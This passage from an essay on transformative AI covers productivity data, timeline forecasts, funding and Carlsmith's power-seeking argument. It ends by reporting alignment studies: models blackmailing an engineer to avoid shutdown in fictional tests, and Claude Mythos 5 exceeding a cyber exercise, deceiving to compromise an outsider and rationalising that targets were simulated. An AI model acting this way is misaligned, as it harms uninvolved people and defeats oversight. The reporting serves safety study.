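Mathematics is nevertheless an unusually favourable field. It requires no laboratory, software can check many of the proofs, and people chose the problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%). This is an impressive result for mathematics, but the same approach wouldn't work for drug trials, because a company can't run thousands of them and keep only the successes.

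These results are good evidence that AI has some of the capacities Karnofsky's condition about scientists requires. It is less certain that they will help cause a transformation, because theorems rarely change production directly. The same reasoning is more likely to contribute by helping with AI research, which METR thinks AI is already speeding up at Anthropic.

### Robots, surveillance and weapons

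Robotics is mainly a possible causal step toward transformative AI, because robots that could do most physical work would remove the bottleneck that remains after AI automates office work. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but success at driving doesn't show that the same methods will let robots repair pipes or care for patients. Surveillance needs less technical progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a government with enough money could already watch people on a large scale, and that whether this permanently weakened dissent depended more on politics than on technology. They also suggested that swarms of armed drones could change war irreversibly, as nuclear weapons did. The relevant evidence for surveillance and weapons is their deployment and its effect on who holds power, since benchmark scores are a poor guide to either.

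### The economic record

Little of this progress is visible in economic statistics. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. HRD America put unemployment at 4.0% in November, which is low by historical standards. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, as Axios reported, partly because companies invested heavily in AI.

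Use of AI is still limited. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. A Gallup survey found that 16% of employees use it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

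US output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when computers and the internet were spreading.

It isn't clear that AI caused the improvement. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Syverson also compared industries and found that those using more AI had gained more, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. It was more than twice as strong when he left out retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. He warned against relying on that result, since leaving out an inconvenient industry is poor statistical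 practice.

The source of the growth also matters, and so far the data look more like an investment boom than a new way of producing things. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compared 2010–2019 with the period since 2023. The contribution of extra capital per worker rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and that of a better-qualified workforce rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Total factor productivity improved only modestly.

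### Slow diffusion or a delayed jump

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and rapid progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on products and adoption. Organisations have to change how they work, and in high-stakes fields they have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

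"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity as a normal technology too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. The paper objects to treating a rise in capability as a rise in impact. The difference between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal data fits this argument well.

History also supports them. Factories could buy electric motors by the 1890s, but US productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s, as Sytsma notes. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around many small motors, which let them put machines wherever the work required.

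However, the same history suggests how AI's effects could be absent for years and then arrive quickly. A reader of Syverson's essay objected that electrification's gains came in jumps rather than smoothly after a delay. A factory gained almost nothing until its owner replaced the whole power system and rebuilt around the new one, and then it gained a great deal. AI might have a similar threshold in each firm, perhaps when agents become reliable enough that nobody has to check every step.

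Statistics can also miss the early gains. When a firm pays employees to redesign its work around AI, accountants record the cost but not the value of the new organisation. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from this unrecorded asset. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that, for some technologies, productivity can be understated for well over a decade.

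AI might also shorten the delay, because it can do some of the reorganising. Agents can write the software that connects them to a company's records, and the company can switch to a better model without waiting for a factory to wear out. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did, but it doesn't help with regulation, customers' trust or managers who don't want to change.

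Slow productivity growth this year can't settle the matter, because both sides expect it. The observations in the table would be more informative over the next few years.

| Observation | Favours slow diffusion | Favours a delayed jump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies reporting a profit effect | Stays near 37% or creeps up as use spreads | Rises sharply, led by firms that have redesigned their work |
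| Gap between benchmark and real-world task length | Stays wide or grows | Narrows quickly |
| Time between AI mastering a kind of work and most firms using it | Many years | A year or two, and shrinking |
| Productivity in industries that use AI heavily | Slightly above that of others | Pulls clearly away |

Present evidence slightly favors the view that AI will spread slowly through the economy as a whole. Naam found that the gap between benchmarks and real work was growing, and the profit figure hasn't changed. The main evidence against this view is the Remote Labor Index, where the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year and could soon reach the level at which clients no longer need a freelancer. Studies of freelancers' earnings by project type would provide a fairly early test.

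### The thresholds in December 2026

| Threshold | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A change like the industrial revolution (Karnofsky's rough definition) | Ordinary productivity growth and low unemployment | No |
| All the work of scientists, on a technology that transforms the world (Karnofsky) | Superhuman results in mathematics, but no such technology | No |
| Most jobs of 2016, or more than half of wages (Karnofsky) | 41.3% on freelance projects, and little physical work | No |
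| At least half of economically useful work (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee) | 14% of work that AI could affect, by Korinek and colleagues' estimate for mid-2026 | No |
| Growth about ten times as fast (Cotra) | US growth of 4.3% at an annual rate | No |
| Productivity growth at least three to five times the average (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | A modest rise in total factor productivity | No |
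| Every task, better than humans (Growiec and colleagues) | Models below Epoch AI's standard for employees | No |
| Irreversible change in one domain (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Mathematics and programming | Probably |
| Irreversible change in most of life (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Wide potential, but no general rise in productivity | Disputable |

Cotra's threshold assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable, so slow growth alone doesn't show that AI falls short of it. But even if AI did the whole 14% of work for free, output could rise by at most 35%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. An economy growing at Cotra's rate would gain that much every 13 months, so today's AI would have to keep improving a great deal to sustain such growth.

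On the condition about scientists, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Since AI research is among the easiest sciences to automate, the model presumably can't do all the work of a biologist either. Mathematics is the field closest to meeting the condition, but people have chosen most of the problems.

Whether language models already qualify is disputable, and depends on whether one counts potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by what a technology could lead to, and it would be odd to deny that language models could eventually change most aspects of life. But they also name a pervasive rise in productivity as a key sign, and that has not happened yet.

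### Whether smaller transformations must come first

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no rule that AI must have an effect like electricity's before it can have one like the industrial revolution's, so the lack of an electricity-sized effect in the economic record doesn't mean that a larger one is still a whole stage away. The agricultural and industrial revolutions each seem to have begun with advances in a single critical technology (the domestication of plants and steam power, respectively), whose effects then grew. That pattern would give some warning, but it rests on only two cases.

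The order probably depends on which work AI becomes good at first. If it improves steadily at ordinary office work, firms will adopt it in stages, and wages, profits and productivity will change long before the effects rival those of the industrial revolution. If AI companies automate their own research first, they could develop far more capable systems while most firms were still learning to use the old ones. The early signs would then appear mainly inside those companies. Some of these signs are public, such as OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, but most of the best evidence about Anthropic is not.

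## Forecasts of transformative AI and what each one predicts

Forecasts for transformative AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to after 2100. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different events, such as the automation of AI research, the automation of every job, or a change in society as large as the adoption of agriculture.

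### Karnofsky's 10% by 2036

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, under his detailed definition, within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

Karnofsky first looked at expert surveys. The one he found most useful was a 2014 survey of prominent AI researchers on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which respondents gave this a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought transformative AI would mostly be easier to achieve, but he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff and that people who reply to such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also considered when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, which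 might already have happened, but thought this had little bearing on what AI could do. He relied more on long discussions with his technical advisers about which problems remained.

In his 2021 essay, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. After the progress of the past two years, 10% by 2036 looks cautious. But 2036 is still ten years away, and no single outcome can show that a 10% forecast was right or wrong.

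### The 2019 survey

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and collected 406 email addresses. They received 164 complete responses, 45 from a conference on human-level AI and the rest from two mainstream ones. Each respondent estimated how many years it would be until each of five scenarios had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In each scenario, AI could do a given share of the tasks people were paid to do, using either many separate systems together or a single broadly capable one.

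| Scenario | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Separate systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Separate systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Counting from 2018, the median answers give even odds that AI will be able to do half of all tasks by 2028 and 99% of them by about 2068. People at the conference on human-level AI expected every milestone sooner, which supports Karnofsky's worry about who answers such surveys.

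The first date hasn't arrived, but the survey's respondents probably overrated the AI of their own time. The median respondent thought AI could do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018 and would do 40% by 2023. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI could affect only 14% of the US economy's work in mid-2026. The comparison is inexact because the survey counted kinds of task, while the economists weighted them by their share of the work.

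The forecast also depends on how researchers summarise the answers. For one broad system doing 99% of tasks, the median time until a 50% chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106 years because a few respondents gave very large numbers. Fifteen respondents effectively answered "never" for at least one scenario. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that producing a single curve means fitting a distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgement.

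The wording of the question can matter even more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, and the 69-year gap can't reflect a considered view about AI.

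### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to replace off-the-cuff answers with a calculation of when someone could afford to train a model large enough to be transformative. She used the brain and its evolution as guides (the "anchors").

1. Estimate how much computing a transformative model would need to run. Cotra's central guess was about 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times a rough estimate for the human brain.
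2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train. The lowest anchor was what a brain does while growing up, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, which makes 10²⁴. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was everything that nervous systems have computed in the course of evolution. Most of the anchors in between came from the amount of data that neural networks need as they grow.
3. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability distribution over the computing required with the methods of 2020.
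4. Project how fast that requirement becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that developers would spend more, up to a limit of about 1% of GDP.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the distribution that someone could afford by that year. If spending doubles every two years and the other two trends each take two and a half years, affordable training grows about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. The method's main attraction is that, at that rate, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about eight years. Its weakness is that it assumes enough computing, with ordinary progress in algorithms, will produce the required abilities.

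Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She did so partly because her view of AI progress had changed and partly because she was using a lower threshold: she had started to picture AI that could automate AI research instead of a model that could transform the economy by itself. Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without transforming the economy, so the simplest reading of her lowest anchor, to which she had given little weight, was wrong.

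She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

### Forecasts made in 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. By 2030 he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Early that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He argues from mathematics, where AI solved famous problems without being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves training and doesn't need a new theory.

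That argument seems right about much of AI research, though METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations suggests poor judgement may hold them back longer than he expects. Patel also doesn't expect all office jobs to be automated at the same time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

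Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the interview, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a feedback loop that produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months on a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not.

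Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the same podcast in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. His forecast seems to have moved considerably earlier since then, although "AGI" in the title and "full automation" may not refer to the same event.

Other forecasts give odds over shorter periods. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as reporting that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

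The newest large panel forecasts a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen would move the even-odds date to about 2057.

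The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's effect would be comparable to agriculture's and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans, for a combined 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's rough definition. The most likely single result, also at 35%, was an effect comparable to electricity's.

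| Event predicted | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Redwood Research (2026) | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo (November 2026) | Slightly above 50% by the end of 2027 |
| AI as good as the best AI researchers | Patel (November 2026) | Within a couple of years |
| Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any expert | Erdil (November 2026) | About 20% before 2029 |
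| Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any expert | Kokotajlo (November 2026) | Above 50% before 2029 |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel (November 2026) | By 2030 |
| AI better than strong professionals at office work | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel (2026) | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Full automation | Erdil (November 2026) | Median 2040 |
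| Ability to do half of the tasks of 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) | Median 2028 |
| Ability to do 99% of the tasks of 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019) | Median 2068 |
| Machines better at every task | Grace and colleagues (2024) | 50% by 2047 |
| Machines better at every occupation | Grace and colleagues (2024) | 50% by 2116 |
| Economic growth ten times as fast | Cotra (2020) | Median about 2050 |
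| Effect on society at least as large as agriculture's | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel (2026) | 35% by 2040 |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition | Karnofsky (2016) | At least 10% by 2036 |

### Definition or disagreement

Some of the spread in these forecasts comes from how the event is defined, since the same people give different dates when asked about different events. In the 2019 survey, raising the threshold from half of all tasks to 99% added 40 years to the forecast. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a change in wording alone added 69 years.

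When people answer the same question differently, the difference comes from their views of the world. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. That gap is smaller than it sounds, because someone at 20% would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. Patel and the expert panel differ by about 20 years on when AI will beat people at office work in general. Their real disagreement is probably larger, since Patel compares AI with the best expert in each field and the panel compares it with a strong professional. However, the panel answered in the spring, before most of the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

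Forecasts differ partly because they predict different events and partly because experts disagree, and the two effects can't be separated exactly. Roughly, for dates in the middle of the century, the choice of event can change a forecast by more than disagreement among experts does. For the next three years, forecasters are predicting nearly the same event, and they disagree mostly about whether automated AI research will keep accelerating.

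A change in one person's forecasts can also have both of these causes. Between early 2020 and November of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2050 to 2030, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. But the first date was for AI on a par with people, and the second was for a "point of no return", which could come earlier.

The panel's forecasts depend on which event is being predicted. Its experts gave a 35% chance that AI would have an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, a possibility Karnofsky's term was designed to allow. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

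### Why nobody can settle the question on the day

A forecast that AI will transform society by a given year can't be checked that year, because whether a change counts as a transformation depends partly on what happens afterwards. In 1820, for example, economic growth was still very slow, and even perfect statistics would not have shown how fast it would later become.

Even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. If the threshold is an economy that doubles every two and a half years, observing one doubling takes that long. A shorter test would produce false alarms. For example, US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, roughly Cotra's threshold, because businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. Someone would also have to establish whether AI caused the growth, and historians still argue about what caused the first industrial revolution.

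### Measurable substitutes

Forecasters therefore choose events that someone can check sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel decide by majority whether AGI exists. This guarantees an answer, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction of the panel's opinion. An earlier survey asked what share of panellists would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* first described the result as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, but its wording changed after a reader objected. A forecaster could answer 23% because they were sure progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, or because they expected the whole panel to agree and thought rapid progress had a 23% chance.

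The AI Futures Project instead defines its "Automated Coder" as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. No company is likely to face that choice in practice, so the group estimates the date from three things it can measure: the length of tasks AI can finish, AI companies' revenue, and how much faster AI makes programmers.

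The estimate based on programmers' speed is simple. Let *u* be the speed-up, and suppose that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's guesses were a speed-up of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible figure, the wait would be 44 months. AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is fairly weak support, because the same people chose the inputs to each method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay would not prove the forecasts wrong if a government had slowed the companies down.

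Forecasters can also check a detailed scenario against events. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By mid-2026 they judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They said their least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI.

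Most forecasts of such substitutes have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

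However, Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Progress on the substitutes can therefore come well before the transformation they are meant to predict. One reason, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, is that programming is only part of AI research, and as AI takes it over, people spend more of their time on the rest. A forecaster could correctly predict the month the Automated Coder arrives and still be wrong by decades about when AI transforms the economy.

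## How safety researchers use the concept

People who work on AI safety have to make decisions before forecasters agree on when transformative AI will arrive. Funders choose grants, researchers choose which models to study, and companies and governments write rules for systems that don't exist yet. The concept of transformative AI has a different role in each decision.

### Choosing what to fund

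Coefficient Giving coined the term under its old name and still organises its AI grants around it. My Research Connect's grant listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, lists the fund's aims as reducing the risk of global catastrophe and helping society prepare for major advances in AI. The fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, and capacity building, which usually means training people and starting organisations.

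In 2016, Karnofsky had to argue that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. The organisation's 2026 appeal for people to found new safety projects, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, takes that possibility for granted and opens by stating that the world "is not ready for transformative AI". Another funder, EA Funds, has used the term to name a new fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes fast, early grants in the same hits-based style that Karnofsky set out in 2016.

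Many people who study current AI systems object that the focus on transformative AI draws attention away from the harm those systems already cause. Police have arrested the wrong people after faulty face-recognition matches, and criminals use cloned voices for fraud. These harms have identifiable victims and often known remedies. By contrast, funders of work to prevent a future catastrophe may never learn whether it helped.

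Coefficient Giving has a fairly good reply on funding, since concern about future AI has clearly not stopped it from spending heavily on people who need help today. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the organisation and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to improve health in poor countries. Of this, $2 billion is for expanded work on malaria.

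But malaria isn't a harm caused by AI, and bed nets don't help someone who was wrongly arrested. The organisation's call for proposals on global health addresses the objection more directly, because it concerns AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the call's budget as $10–30 million and notes that the call is not meant for building new AI tools. The budget is less than 1% of the commitment to GiveWell's programmes.

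Some safety work also helps with present harms. For example, a method for detecting when an AI agent deceives its user is useful now, whatever happens later. The objection that safety work takes resources away from present harms is stronger when the resource is the time of legislators and journalists, because donors can't easily buy more of it. A parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose whether to focus it mainly on face recognition or on systems that might escape human control.

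A newer worry is where AI safety funding comes from. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Even if no donor interferes with an investigation, safety researchers funded by AI wealth have a reason to hope the companies do well.

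### Arguing about the risk of catastrophe

Carlsmith set out one of the most explicit arguments that AI could permanently take power from humanity. He began with the idea that intelligent agents can transform the world, so building agents much more intelligent than people is dangerous. Some writers support this by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

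Joseph Carlsmith's main hypothesis in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" is that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner will tend to have a reason to gain and keep it. An AI system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. This would make it different from other dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

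Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
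| Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

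Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He called the estimate highly unstable. He mainly hoped that stating the premises separately would make disagreements easier to locate.

AI has advanced so quickly that 65% now looks low for the first premise. But raising it to 95% increases the total only to about 7.5%. Leaving it at 65% and raising the two 40% premises to 60% increases the total to about 12%. The result therefore depends more on whether developers can control such systems, and whether people can recover if control fails, than on whether the technology arrives by 2070.

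Critics have challenged several of the premises. Drexler's case for bounded AI services, discussed earlier, challenges the one about incentives, because it implies people can get most of the benefits without handing strategic decisions to agents. His case looked more convincing in 2019, before companies were competing to sell agents that work for days, although those agents mostly don't make strategic decisions.

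Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that intelligence need not come with a drive to dominate, since animals evolved that drive for reasons that don't apply to machines. Their argument bears on the premises about unintended power-seeking, but under Carlsmith's hypothesis a system without such a drive could still seek power as a means to some other goal. That goal would have to be broad enough for power in the world to be useful, and training may or may not produce such goals.

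The premise about permanent loss of power is probably the easiest to doubt. Damage of $1 trillion is about 1% of the world's yearly output, and people would presumably respond by shutting systems down and changing how they build them. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations adopt AI slowly in high-stakes fields is another reason for doubt, since a system can't easily misuse authority that nobody has given it. The reply is that the systems would be planning around these responses, and that competing companies and countries may be reluctant to stop.

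Other critics think Carlsmith's method understates the risk. Six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%, so someone who sets each probability slightly too low can end up with a total that is much too low. Carlsmith included an appendix to guard against this. His estimate also leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a person using it as a weapon.

If AI did take power from nearly all of humanity, it would be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition, which doesn't require the change to be good. But transformative AI isn't one of Carlsmith's premises. The systems he describes could fall short of AGI, and his argument doesn't depend on explosive growth or on AI rapidly improving itself. It is consistent with GDP growing by 3% a year until the day people lose control. The concept of transformative AI describes how much is at stake in his argument, but his reasons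 for thinking a takeover might happen concern what the systems can do and what they aim for.

### Present models as stand-ins for later ones

Nobody can run experiments on transformative AI, so safety researchers study current models. This works only if the results carry over from tests to real use, and from current models to much more capable ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. Earlier research at Anthropic had found that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, and the habits it learned there didn't fully extend to situations where it used tools and acted on its own.

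Researchers first trained the model Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test. This only reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than having to resist temptation itself, worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on cases like the test improved scores on that test, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. A good result on a familiar test can therefore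 mean that developers have corrected the behaviour it measures without addressing the underlying cause.

Most of these experiments used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence on whether the methods would keep working as models became more capable. They hoped researchers could address such limits "before transformative AI is built".

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In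 the most serious case, it used deception to try to compromise the software project of someone unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 presumably received this training too. If so, good behaviour in fictional dilemmas did not carry over reliably to a long and difficult technical task.

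The programmer Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and several similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Both points are useful for planning the next test, but they don't establish whether the model would have stopped if it had understood that its target was a real person.

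Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real and outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could do no harm, or asked it direct questions.

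With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm someone. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do during a task.

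When the researchers asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking it was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the person used AI coding tools as evidence that the person was a staged character, although many real programmers use them. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They called this motivated reasoning and suspected that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but could not confirm this without more information about Anthropic's training.

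They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
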